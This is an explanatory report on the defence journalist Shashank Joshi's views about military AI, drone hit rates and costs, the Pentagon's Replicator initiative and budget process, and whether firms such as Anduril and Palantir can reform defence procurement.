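# Shashank Joshi on US-China military AI competition and defence procurement

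## Who is Shashank Joshi, and how does he think AI changes military power?

Shashank Joshi is a British journalist who writes about war, intelligence and military technology. He joined The Economist in 2018 and was its defence editor for nearly eight years. He is now its Washington bureau chief, a move that Roush (2026) reported in April in *Joshi named Washington bureau chief for The Economist*. While he was defence editor, AI went from trials into daily use on the front in Ukraine, and armed forces began to spend heavily on it, partly for fear that rivals would get ahead. Joshi has written and spoken about what AI does for an army, why Western governments are slow to buy it, and how far China has got with it.

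Before becoming a journalist, he was a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think-tank in London. He later sat on its advisory board and is now a Distinguished Fellow there, according to RUSI's biographical page, *Shashank Joshi*. He has written books on Iran's nuclear programme and India's armed forces. In February 2025 the French defence ministry invited him to give the keynote on AI and war at a Paris summit.

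Two weeks later, Joshi explained his thinking at length in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast from 26 February 2025. Jordan Schneider interviewed him together with Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who had worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under President Biden. Joshi told Schneider that he sees his job "as not giving people the answers". He wants readers to hear the arguments experts are having with one another, including the dull ones. If Horowitz persuades him that understanding innovation requires understanding budgets, he will hide a discussion of budgets inside an article about drones.

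This method makes it harder to tell what Joshi himself thinks. Much of his writing fairly reports other people's positions, and those people may have a stake in them. Horowitz, for example, helped to drive Replicator, the Pentagon's initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and says openly that this biases him.

### Which words are his

The Economist makes the problem worse because it prints most of its articles without a byline. It says its articles are often the work of a "hive mind", in which staff debate the editorials together, journalists share the writing, and editors rework some pieces heavily. Semafor's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* found the rule still in force in February 2026. An unsigned article on military AI from Joshi's time as defence editor may therefore be wholly, partly or not at all his, so it is safest to attribute it to the newspaper.

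The Economist does name the writers of special reports and of retiring editors' farewell pieces, and it identifies its journalists in audio and video. Joshi is named in *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield*, which opens a seven-chapter special report on the future of warfare. His long essay on leaving the defence post, *WARS ARE HARD TO WIN* (2026), refers to its writer only as "our defence editor" and "your correspondent", but an Economist newsletter, *Smart tech is making war a dumber choice*, names him as the author of both the essay and the accompanying editorial.

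The essay's prediction that future formations will be "wildly unmanned" comes from Matt Van Wagenen, a retired American general. Joshi himself says this "may be going too far".

### Insight, autonomy and decision support

Joshi told Schneider that he sorts military AI into three categories. Insight is intelligence analysis, such as using software to find Russian tanks in satellite images. Autonomy means a machine does part of its task with little or no human supervision. His main example is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone or missile over the last stretch to its target without a pilot's signal.

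The remaining heading, decision support, covers software that combines data from many sources and suggests targets or actions to commanders. Joshi's example is the theatre-wide system that American headquarters in Europe have used to help Ukraine. It combines phone records, radio emissions and satellite radar images into one picture so that commanders can act faster than the Russians. The Economist's unsigned briefing *Model major-general* (2024) gives a smaller example, the Ukrainian program GIS Arta, which collates reports of Russian targets and lists them for artillery batteries according to the commander's priorities.

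Joshi expects AI's transformative effects to come from decision support, though he admits that it is hard to define and that few people outside the armed forces understand it. He points to coordination, since a better image classifier helps an analyst and a better chip helps a drone, but a shared picture of the battlefield affects what every unit does next. The briefing in The Economist reports a similar argument from two retired generals, Clint Hinote and Mick Ryan. They argue that drones alone merely disrupt war, and that the transformation comes when armies connect them to digital command systems and networks of sensors.

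Joshi writes in his farewell essay that British targeting staff work with more than 270 applications on 20 computer systems, some so incompatible that a person on a swivel chair has to roll between terminals. A good part of the gain from decision support may come from fixing this fragmentation, without very advanced AI.

Joshi's essay in The Economist gives evidence both for and against the value of faster targeting. In February 2022 Russia's opening strikes hit places that Ukrainian air-defence units had just left. Joshi writes that if Russia had updated its targets more quickly, it might have changed the course of the war. But the American campaign against Iran in 2026 struck about 400 targets a day and 13,000 in all, and American intelligence estimated that Iran still had 75% of its missile launchers and 70% of its missiles. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven, the American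 targeting system, could produce 5,000 targets a day when combined with a large language model. Joshi doubts that ten times the targets would have brought anything like ten times the result, and he warns that counting targets tends to become a substitute for strategy. When he calls decision support "transformative", he therefore means that it can transform how fast a force finds and strikes targets. He is now plainly sceptical that the strikes will achieve a political aim.

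The headings also overlap, as Joshi recognises. In his Paris speech, summarised in *Paris AI Action Summit* (Tilenni, 2025), he said that the line between AI that offers intelligence and AI that takes command decisions was blurring, which made human control difficult to maintain. A ranked list of targets is formally a suggestion, but it is close to a decision if an officer has only seconds to approve each target.

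### What terminal guidance does to the cost of a hit

Joshi gives his most concrete numbers for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using video goggles, usually over a radio link. Jammers near the target cut that link, often in the last seconds of the flight. Joshi told Schneider that an average pilot hits the target with perhaps 15-20% of drones, and a pilot in an elite unit with up to 70-75%. With AI terminal guidance, the operator selects the target while the drone is still outside the jammer's range, a few hundred metres away or in some cases up to two kilometres, and the software flies the drone the rest of the way. Joshi said the hit rate with this guidance is over 80%, after about 30 minutes of training.

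A simple calculation shows why he thought this mattered. If a drone costs $500 (an illustrative price, not one Joshi gave), adding a guidance chip for $100, the lowest price in The Economist's 2024 briefing, raises the cost to $600. The cost per hit is the cost of one drone divided by the hit rate.

| Operator | Hit rate | Cost of each drone | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, no guidance | 17.5% | $500 | about $2,860 |
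| Elite pilot, no guidance | 72.5% | $500 | about $690 |
| Operator with 30 minutes' training, AI guidance | 80% | $600 | $750 |

On these figures, the chip cuts the cost per hit by almost three-quarters for the average pilot but does not lower it for the elite pilot. Its benefit is therefore to reduce the need for elite pilots. Joshi stressed this effect for Europe, whose small armies have few reserves and would have to train replacements in the middle of a war.

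The 80% deserves some suspicion. Joshi took the unguided rates from Ukrainian pilots, but he said he was seeing the guided rate from the organisations that build the systems, which have a commercial interest in a high figure. The number had also circulated as a forecast. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official cited by the Christian Science Monitor put the success rate at 30-50% for most FPV units and as low as 10% for new pilots, and predicted about 80% once AI arrived. The closest match to Joshi's figures is in Kateryna Bondar's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. As Breaking Defense (2025) reported, Bondar found that autonomous navigation raised success from 10-20% to around 70-80%. The figures agree well, but the report dates from within weeks of Joshi's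 interview, so it cannot show how the technology performed afterwards.

Later evidence is mixed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, noted that such drones still needed an operator to identify the target. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle moving over rough ground. By November 2025, another pilot was describing a strike at 20 kilometres, apparently on a tank, that his crew could not have made without AI, in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely to FPV drones in 2025 and to larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* relays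 a success rate above 80% for one of these larger types, the Hornet. The figure comes from a Russian Telegram channel, which has little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success, but the Hornet is a different aircraft from the one Joshi was discussing.

A rival solution is for an FPV drone to trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves the pilot in control with no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reported in September that such drones made up 70% of the National Guard's drones, up from about a fifth. Such a large shift to cable would be surprising if a $100 chip reliably gave any novice an 80% hit rate.

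So 80% looks like the hit rate the technology can achieve in good conditions, and it would be rash to treat it as an average for the front. The economic argument still largely holds at lower rates. In the example above, the chip pays for itself once it lifts an average pilot's hit rate from 17.5% to about 21%. At 40%, half of Joshi's figure, a hit costs $1,500, little more than half the unguided price. The argument is weaker if the starting rate is higher. If ordinary units already hit with 40% of their drones, an unguided hit costs $1,250 and the chip saves much less. A hit also doesn't always disable the target. Joshi's farewell essay describes a Ukrainian brigade that in 2025 needed more than 60 FPV drones to stop two heavily modified armoured vehicles.

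### Precise mass and the high-low mix

Terminal guidance is part of a wider change that Horowitz named "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. For half a century accuracy was expensive and therefore scarce. The Economist's *KILLER DRONES PIONEERED IN UKRAINE ARE THE WEAPONS OF THE FUTURE* (2024) puts the cost of an American GPS-guided artillery shell at $100,000 and notes that European countries ran out of smart weapons over Libya in 2011. Jamming then made the shells less accurate. Joshi's essay reports that their hit rate in Ukraine fell from 70% to 6% within a few months, which raises the cost per hit from about $143,000 to nearly $1.7m. That is more than two thousand times the $750 figure for a small drone, though the comparison is loose because the shell carries a heavier charge.

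Joshi told Schneider that "the capability per dollar is going up and up," but left open whether this amounts to a revolution. He questioned whether the gain would be as large for longer-range weapons. A drone that flies 15 kilometres to attack infantry can use motors, a frame and electronics from the consumer industry. Much less of that technology is usable in a jet-powered weapon that must fly much further, get past air defences and perhaps carry a thermal camera.

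Horowitz replied that the comparison was based on the old way of fighting, in which one superb missile evades every defence. Iran's Shahed-136 flies more than 1,000 kilometres and is far cruder than an American cruise missile, which costs around $3m, but an army fires it in salvos to wear down the defences so that the better missile can get through. He also mentioned a Pentagon request for a long-range cruise missile costing $150,000 to $300,000.

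Events since then have partly supported Joshi's view. The gains did move outward in 2026, to drones such as the Hornet that attack supply routes between 30 and 120 kilometres behind the front. At longer ranges the record is worse. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*, from June 2026, describes a "long and steep decline" in the effectiveness of the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main deep-strike drones, with only tentative signs of recovery. This does not refute Horowitz, since defenders still use up ammunition when they shoot a drone down, but it suggests that cheap long-range weapons lose effectiveness faster than their prices alone would imply.

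If cheap weapons can do only some jobs, an armed force needs a "high-low mix" of a few expensive, highly capable weapons and many cheap, simpler ones. Joshi thinks low-cost strike drones can already replace anti-tank missiles in many roles. They cannot replace the Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile, which no country can afford to buy in the same numbers as drones. He is also wary of generalising from the fighting in the open fields of the Donbas, where almost anything that moves is a Russian vehicle. In a fight for Tallinn or Taipei, targeting software would have to distinguish targets from civilian vehicles such as school buses.

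Joshi said he does not know what the right proportions are: "That's where I'm struggling to understand all of this." Horowitz answered that the mix differs between countries and wars, and that a force of expensive weapons alone makes sense only if wars are short. This is sensible but gives defence ministries little to plan with, and they cannot wait. Joshi noted that the Royal Air Force believes an autonomous fighter will not be viable before 2040, and that because aircraft take so long to build, it has to bet now on whether that is right.

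By May 2026 Joshi had grown more impatient with the phrase "high-low mix". In his farewell essay he says "have-it-all" generals and admirals use it to embrace the new weapons while still buying tanks, destroyers and fighter jets. William Owen, who edits Military Strategy Magazine, argues in the essay that $3,000 FPV drones would be mostly irrelevant against a force with first-rate Israeli equipment and training. Joshi himself observes that piloted jets with high-end missiles made the most serious strikes in the 2025 clash between India and Pakistan. But he writes that ministries have not been spending in line with the talk of a mix, and that armies that have not fought this kind of war are much more likely to be investing too little in it than too much.

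## Why does the Pentagon find it hard to buy cheap drones quickly?

Replicator is the Pentagon's best-known attempt to fund cheap weapons. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it on 28 August 2023. She promised "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones a force can accept losing, across several domains such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. Replicator was meant to deter China's armed forces, the PLA, in the Pacific.

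Hicks also wanted to show how fast the Pentagon could buy with the powers it already had, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history she and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, published in June 2026. Replicator was therefore not a new office or budget programme. The armed services made most of the purchases. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, coordinated the purchases and followed up on delays.

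The Pentagon can take one to two years to agree on a military need and choose a system to meet it, because each office waits for the one before it to sign. Hicks's team put the officials on the same secure call and finished in about three months. She approved the first systems in December 2023, and troops received some of them in May 2024.

Much of the list remains secret. At a Brookings Institution event in August 2025, recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), former officials named some of the purchases:

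- Switchblade 600 loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and small reconnaissance drones for the army
- Altius-600 loitering munitions for the marines
- uncrewed boats for the navy
- work on a cheaper long-range strike weapon with the air force
- software to let different machines communicate and operate together

### How a budget request becomes money

Horowitz told Schneider that the Pentagon's whole budget cycle takes two years "in the best of times". If one of the services decided in the summer of 2023 that it wanted a new drone, the earliest budget request that could include it was the one for fiscal year 2025, because the president had already sent Congress the request for 2024. The service would put the drone in its proposal, the Pentagon's leaders would fit it into a five-year plan, and the president would send the whole request to Congress in March 2024.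 The armed services committees in the House and Senate would then write a law authorising programmes, and the appropriations committees would provide the money, line by line. If everyone kept to the timetable, the service could start spending on 1 October 2024.

Congress rarely passes the defence budget by the October deadline. When it misses the deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely limits spending to the previous year's budget lines and amounts. Hicks and Sherman calculate that the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under such stopgaps since 2011. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late. It never passed a regular budget for 2025, and the stopgap lasted all year. That stopgap barred new programmes unless a House or Senate draft budget had already provided for them, according to the *FY 2025 Budget Execution Flexibilities Memo*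 from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself.

Officials can get around the budget calendar by reprogramming, which means moving money that Congress has already approved from one line to another. They first look for a line where some of the money will probably go unspent. They can usually move a small amount and report it to Congress later, but they need approval in advance for a large one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject, eight legislators must agree, namely the chairman and the senior opposition member of each of four committees.

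The threshold is $15m, which would not buy four Patriot missiles, according to The Economist's unsigned leader of February 2025, reposted by SigmaLive as *Will Donald Trump and Elon Musk wreck or reform the Pentagon?* The figure has moved up and down. In 2019 it ranged from $10m for research to $20m for procurement, according to the Section 809 Panel, a commission on defence buying, which complained that the limits had kept up with neither inflation nor the budget. By 2021 there was a $10m limit, according to a Congressional Research Service primer from that period.

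If Congress raised the threshold, that would help with small adjustments, but it would not have freed Replicator from the need for advance approval. A new programme needs that approval whatever it costs, and so does a larger order of a major item such as an aircraft or a missile. The overall legal ceiling on transfers was high enough, but officials had no quick way to get eight legislators to agree. For 2024 Congress allowed the Pentagon to transfer up to $6bn under its general authority, according to the primer's 2024 edition, which was about twelve times what Replicator needed that year.

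In early 2024 the Pentagon asked to move funds to Replicator from accounts that were underspending. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, had warned against taking money from the budget for long-range anti-ship missiles, and Hicks assured him that she would not. Senate appropriators then cancelled the money in the accounts the Pentagon had offered and added it to the overdue 2024 budget for Replicator. This was quicker than waiting for all four committees to review the request. The budget documents list "more than $200,000,000", and Hicks and Sherman confirm that the real total was higher. For the second batch of systems, Hicks told whoever nominated a weapon to find the money for it, with an exception for shared software.

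### How much money was it?

Horowitz told Schneider that reprogramming 0.05% of the defence budget took over 40 briefings to Congress. The Economist's leader gives the figures as 0.5% and almost 40 meetings. The meeting counts are close, but the percentages differ by a factor of ten. On a budget of about $850bn, 0.05% is $425m and 0.5% is $4.25bn.

Only the lower figure fits Horowitz's description of the sum as "less than a billion dollars". It also fits the cost Hicks announced in March 2024, about $1bn spread roughly equally over two years, or about 0.06% of the budget each year. But the newspaper probably did not invent its figure, because Hicks told reporters in November 2023, before she had published a dollar amount, that Replicator would cost "about 0.5 percent" of the defence budget.

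The correction strengthens the complaint. At $425m and 40 briefings, officials had to brief Congress once for roughly every $10m they wanted to move.

It would be unfair to blame Joshi for the error, since he used the 0.05% figure in the interview and the leader is unsigned. He is more closely connected to the long briefing that accompanied the leader. Horowitz credited him on the podcast with an Economist article "on some of these questions", and a post on Joshi's Bluesky account promoted the briefing as "our cover story".

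### Joshi's diagnosis

Discussing Replicator, Joshi told Schneider that the Pentagon cannot make large changes if it has to plead with legislators over $15m at a time. He wants appropriators to trust officials with flexible money, avoid micromanaging them, and judge them on the results after six months. He also expects local politics to interfere, since a member of Congress may care only that the drone factory is in his state.

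The other half of his remedy is permission to fail, an idea he took from a December 2024 lecture at RUSI by Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then head of Britain's armed forces. Radakin said Britain had innovated quickly for Ukraine because it had used different permissions that favoured speed and accepted risk. When officers tried to bring the same methods into the mainstream, he said, "our system tends to suffocate the opportunities". He proposed running two systems side by side. Nuclear weapons and other core projects would remain "fail-safe", with safeguards against failure at every step. A growing share of other projects would be "safe to fail", so that one could collapse without doing much harm.

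Joshi would put small, cheap systems in the second group and keep missile submarines and bombers in the first. This makes sense because the buyer learns something from a failed $5m drone trial and loses little money, whereas a submarine that fails at sea can kill its crew. If both go through the same checks, the buyer pays for precautions the drone does not need.

Replicator did not fit neatly into either group. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's deputy head, said at Brookings that her team had deliberately bet on some new systems that might not work, and that a few did not deliver all they needed to within two years. But Hicks had publicly promised thousands of systems by a fixed date. That made it hard for the program to be safe to fail, because every failed bet took money away from reaching that number, and critics were ready to check whether it was met.

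Kumar also disagrees with part of Joshi's diagnosis. She thought the Pentagon's innovation problem came far more from its culture than from its budget or legal powers. Senate appropriators complained similarly in July 2023 that the Pentagon had not fully used the reprogramming authority it already had, and that Congress typically approved most requests for mid-year starts. The appropriators had a reason to guard that approval because, according to Hicks and Sherman, transfers of defence money without congressional consent in 2019 and 2020 had angered some of them. Horowitz, who wants "a new bargain" with the appropriators, concedes that each of their rules exists because of something the Pentagon once did.

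The Replicator episode supports Joshi's complaint about time better than his complaint about trust. Congress was slow and there were far too many briefings, but it gave its approval. It has since moved some way towards his remedy. DIU received $983m for 2024, part of which it could spend on research, production or maintenance as it chose, and a spending law in July 2025 raised DIU's flexible funding from $1bn to $2bn. These changes help little if the rest of the budget is late.

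### What Replicator delivered

William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Biden, once advised people who heard an exciting story about innovation to ask when the product would go into production, how many would be made and what each would cost. Horowitz thought this attitude belonged to 1995, but the questions are still good ones to ask about Replicator.

T.S. Allen, an army officer who directed the drone effort at DIU until about June 2025, gave the clearest public count. He told the Brookings audience that "hundreds" of drones had reached the forces by the time he left, with thousands more on contract. The deadline was August 2025, and Hicks and Sherman write that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough by then. Pete Hegseth, President Trump's defence secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that the initiative had made "enormous strides", a claim that Responsible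 Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* treated with some scepticism. On the public evidence, Replicator probably missed its target, although the secrecy leaves some room for doubt.

The unit cost is also unclear. If the whole $1bn had bought 3,000 systems, each would have cost about $330,000. Some of the money went on software and testing, so the true average was lower, but still far above the $500 that a drone can cost in Ukraine.

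Replicator's defenders say the number was never the main point. Hicks and Sherman argue that the programme showed the services a faster way to buy, gave many young companies their first Pentagon contract and made Congress more willing to spend. Allen's best example is an army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. A year later it had Switchblades and reconnaissance drones, which the commander counted among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen described the brigade's change as going "from zero to one", and said land forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

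The evidence that Replicator sped up buying is fairly strong, since a first delivery within nine months is quick for the Pentagon. The larger claim, that it led to more spending on drones, is harder to test. Spending did rise sharply in 2025, but Congress was also seeing the value of drones in the war in Ukraine, and the people who credit Replicator are mostly those who ran it.

### What came next

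The Trump administration kept the idea behind Replicator but split up the work. A new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator in 2025. It concentrates on larger attack drones, according to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force. A joint task force took over counter-drone defence, which had been Replicator's second phase. Small attack drones went to the new Drone Dominance Program.

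This scheme looks more like what Radakin had in mind. Companies bring their drones to a competition called a Gauntlet, military operators fly them, and the best performers get orders. If a drone performs badly, its maker misses out on a contract and the Pentagon has spent very little on it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that only 24% of the drones in the first round managed to fly 10 kilometres. In the second round, which ended in September, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first round, plans to buy about 60,000 after the second, and wants more than 200,000 by 2027.

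Deliveries have lagged behind orders. Edwards (2026) reports in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* that by June the Pentagon had accepted its first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 further drones to the services. Two months later, Roblin (2026) found in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that a lack of parts was delaying deliveries from the winning companies.

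In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to American forces in the Middle East that year, for about $782m. But more than 24,000 of them were defences against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

| Delivered to the Middle East in 2026 | Number |
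|---|---|
| Counter-drone systems | over 24,000 |
| One-way attack drones | over 1,300 |
| Uncrewed boats and submarines | over 100 |

The 1,300 attack drones sent to the Middle East are still real progress. The American military's first squadron of such drones had deployed there only in late 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). But Hicks had designed Replicator for the Pacific.

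The Pentagon has meanwhile kept reorganising. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned weapons and the defences against them. In September he proposed going further with an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The timetable, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for talks with Congress on the command's buying powers by 31 December, a nominated commander by 7 January, and a first working version by October 2027. Creating the command requires a law. If Congress doesn't pass one, the officials in charge propose that Hegseth delegate powers he already has. That may be faster, but it is a poor way to earn the trust Joshi thinks the Pentagon needs.

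### Why the West cannot simply copy Ukraine

Schneider asked Joshi why America could not match Ukraine, which he said was building a million and a half drones a year. At that rate, it would take Ukraine less than two months to build the 200,000 drones that the Pentagon wants by 2027. Joshi gave four reasons.

Ukraine is at war and has dropped many of its rules. A company there can put a warhead factory near a town, which British or American safety officials would not allow. Ukrainian drones also contain many Chinese parts, and American law prevents the Pentagon from buying drones built that way. Western governments often demand protection against jamming, radiation and hacking, so a drone that satisfies a Ukrainian brigade might fail a Western audit. Finally, Ukraine had a strong software industry before the war and has in effect nationalised it, whereas Western governments cannot order their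 programmers to build weapons.

A government has more control over some of these reasons than others. Only war, or something close to it, would change the first and the last. The government chooses its technical standards, and they are the easiest of the four to relax for a drone that will fly only once. Fixing the supply of parts would take money and time. The shortages of 2026 suggest that Joshi was right to worry about supply, though DIU officials say that the drones in the second Gauntlet were cheaper than those in the first and relied more on American industry.

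Horowitz accepted all four reasons but was more hopeful about cost, because what counts as attritable depends on the size of the defence budget. America can afford to lose weapons that Ukraine cannot. By that standard the cruise missile he had mentioned is cheap, since some existing missiles cost a million dollars or more. This argument works well for long-range weapons, but less well for an infantry unit that loses dozens of drones a day.

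Joshi's example of the trade-off is Helsing, a German defence company. In Ukraine its software has to run on airframes that various local factories build to different designs, and the resulting drones are cheap and good enough. In southern Germany it makes its own drones for NATO countries, with a supply chain it controls and hardware designed around the software. Joshi expects these to be better integrated and more expensive. Horowitz wondered why Germany was not buying the thousands of drones Helsing was making for Ukraine.

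### Betting on 2040

Buyers of combat aircraft can't change their minds after a few months, as buyers of small drones can, so the Royal Air Force must already rely on its 2040 estimate for an autonomous fighter. Joshi said the estimate depends on the tasks the RAF thinks the aircraft would have to perform, and acknowledged that it might be "ultra conservative". Britain will be short of fighters if it counts on autonomy and the software isn't ready. But if it wrongly assumes that autonomy will come late, it will have spent a fortune on cockpits and pilots that its rivals no longer need.

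Horowitz bets that armed forces underestimate how quickly AI will improve, but thinks they may be right about how long it takes to design and build an aircraft. The software could be ready well before the RAF's estimate of 2040 but have no aircraft to fly, for "bureaucratic and budgetary reasons". The estimate would then prove right because procurement was slow.

Governments could partly solve this by buying the aircraft and its software separately, so that they can replace the software as it improves. The US Air Force has started to do this. In June 2026 it gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted jets, while six other companies compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). A wingman is a more modest machine than a fighter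 that replaces the pilot, so the contracts aren't evidence that the RAF is wrong.

Britain has less room to hedge. Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, described its emphasis on uncrewed systems to The Economist in June as a bold bet, with "no margin for error" if procurement is slow. RUSI records his comments in *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026).

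## Can Palantir, Anduril and other technology firms fix defence procurement?

Anduril is one of the younger American firms that promise to sell weapons faster and more cheaply than the prime contractors, the large established arms makers. It is building one of the US Air Force's drone wingmen, and also makes air and sea drones, anti-drone weapons and Lattice, software that connects sensors, vehicles and weapons. Palantir sells software that combines and analyses data, including a general platform called Foundry and the Pentagon's targeting system, Maven. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sells the Pentagon launches and a satellite network.

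### Who pays when a weapon costs too much?

The primes do much of their work under cost-plus contracts, in which the government repays a company's expenses and adds a profit. The newcomers mostly develop products with their own money and then sell them at a fixed price, according to an unsigned April 2026 article in The Economist, *Defence upstarts Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX are changing how the United States*.

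Suppose a company expects a weapon to cost $100m. It could agree a fee of $10m on top of its costs, or a fixed price of $120m (the figures are illustrative).

| Actual cost | Cost-plus: government pays | Cost-plus: company's profit | Fixed price: government pays | Fixed price: company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $110m | $10m | $120m | $20m |
| $150m | $160m | $10m | $120m | $30m loss |

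Under a cost-plus contract, the company makes the same profit whether or not it overspends. This can be reasonable for a new submarine, whose cost nobody can estimate well, but it gives the company little reason to hurry or save.

The Economist's unsigned leader of February 2025, which SigmaLive reposted, used spaceflight to illustrate the benefits of fixed-price contracts. NASA offered them to companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and SpaceX built a successful capsule for much less than Boeing, whose own capsule had yet to fly a successful mission. But Boeing had a fixed-price contract too, and had to absorb billions of dollars in overruns. This protected the taxpayer without making Boeing any better at building capsules, and a start-up might not survive a loss that a company of Boeing's size can.

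The leader also complained of a lack of competition, writing that America had 51 prime contractors at the end of the cold war and that five now take 86% of the Pentagon's money. The 86% can't be right as written. Aboulafia (2026), in *April 2026 Letter*, puts the annual revenue of Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, at $75bn. Five companies of that size would take in $375bn, less than half of a budget of about $850bn. The newspaper compares the 86% with the 6% that once went to firms specialising in defence, so it may be the share of a narrower category, such as weapons spending, that goes to all such specialists. The fall from 51 prime contractors to five is still reason enough to want more competitors.

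### Breaking the Pentagon, or failing to move it

Joshi was warier than the leader. He spoke to Schneider five weeks into President Trump's second term, soon after Trump announced that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team, would turn to the Pentagon. Joshi feared that people who had disrupted other industries would "break everything", and said that DOGE's recklessness worried him as a citizen of an allied country. He also feared that they would change very little because they did not know how to win over Congress. People do not learn to handle the local politics of defence spending by succeeding with cars and rockets, and Joshi did not expect Trump's sway over Congress to change those politics.

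Horowitz was more hopeful. He found Pete Hegseth's testimony on defence innovation coherent and close to what reformers like himself had been saying for years. He heard similar points from Stephen Feinberg, Trump's nominee for deputy secretary, and thought the president had strong leverage with Congress if he chose to use it. But he had "no argument" with Joshi's point about political skill, and found some early signs concerning.

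Horowitz's reading of the plans proved largely accurate. *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* (Liang, 2025) describes the reforms Hegseth announced in November 2025. A single official now manages a group of related programmes and can make trade-offs between them. Buyers are to make more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from some federal purchasing rules. Contracts are to reward early delivery and penalise delay. Where it can afford to, the Pentagon is to keep two competing suppliers until production starts.

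Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, credited the administration for these plans and listed ways they could fail. The Pentagon would be asking a shrinking workforce to make faster decisions. It also wanted a reserve fund for promising weapons, an idea Congress has been sceptical of before. Joshi had this obstacle in mind, since Hegseth can rewrite the Pentagon's own rules but needs appropriators to provide flexible money.

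The reforms also rely heavily on competition. The Pentagon wants to check contractors' costs less, on the theory that rival bids will keep prices down. That is plausible for small drones, which many companies can make, but much less so for a nuclear missile. Boeing dropped out of the contest to build the Sentinel missile in 2019, leaving only one bidder, and the programme later ran 81% over its estimate. Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center, whom Liang quotes, warns that without detailed cost accounts the government cannot meaningfully challenge a company that overcharges. Dumbacher and colleagues add that the reforms move away from fixed-price contracts, which would give up the best protection the newcomers offer taxpayers.

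Looser rules do not automatically favour new firms. In August 2025 the navy used an "other transaction" agreement for prototype work on a nuclear-capable cruise missile, and four of the five awards went to traditional contractors.

Joshi seems to have underestimated the technology firms' political skill. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a campaign to change the Pentagon's buying rules, in which Palantir's Shyam Sankar called for a "defense Reformation" and Anduril published a 7,000-word programme. When The Economist asked an insider at one of the new firms whether it might lobby state by state, as the primes do, he replied, "Hell yeah." Firms that learn to influence Congress will probably want to protect their own programmes once they have them. Scott Bledsoe, who sold his drone company to Anduril because it was too small to win a big contract, worries about "a new breed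 of legacy primes".

The February 2025 leader warned of a related risk, that Musk and other military-technology executives would use DOGE to increase their own power and wealth. Musk left the government that May, but conflicts of interest remained. Donald Trump junior is a partner in a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anduril, and in April 2026 the president praised Palantir on social media, giving its stock-market ticker, after a short-seller attacked the company. In October he said that taxpayers would receive a 40% stake in a new Anduril shipyard in Maryland. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, reports that the navy's contract there is worth up to $2.9bn and that the president did not explain how the stake would work. If the stake is real, the government will profit when its own supplier does well, which is awkward for a customer that should bargain hard.

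### Production numbers and unit costs

LaPlante began his advice about production dates, quantities and unit costs with a jibe at the technology industry: "The Tech Bros are not helping us much." Schneider read the remark aloud on the podcast. Joshi did not take a side, but Horowitz said it was profoundly wrong even at the time. He argued that anyone who values only a few superb weapons will undervalue cheap ones, and that the existing system fails LaPlante's test anyway, because every major American weapons programme is late, over budget or both. He added that LaPlante later said he had learned from the Houthis, the Yemeni group that attacked ships in the Red Sea, that cheap munitions were possible.

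Horowitz is right about the record of the old system, but LaPlante's questions are still reasonable. Some small companies can now answer them. SpektreWorks, an Arizona start-up, unveiled a prototype of its LUCAS attack drone, and American forces were using the drone against Iran eight months later.

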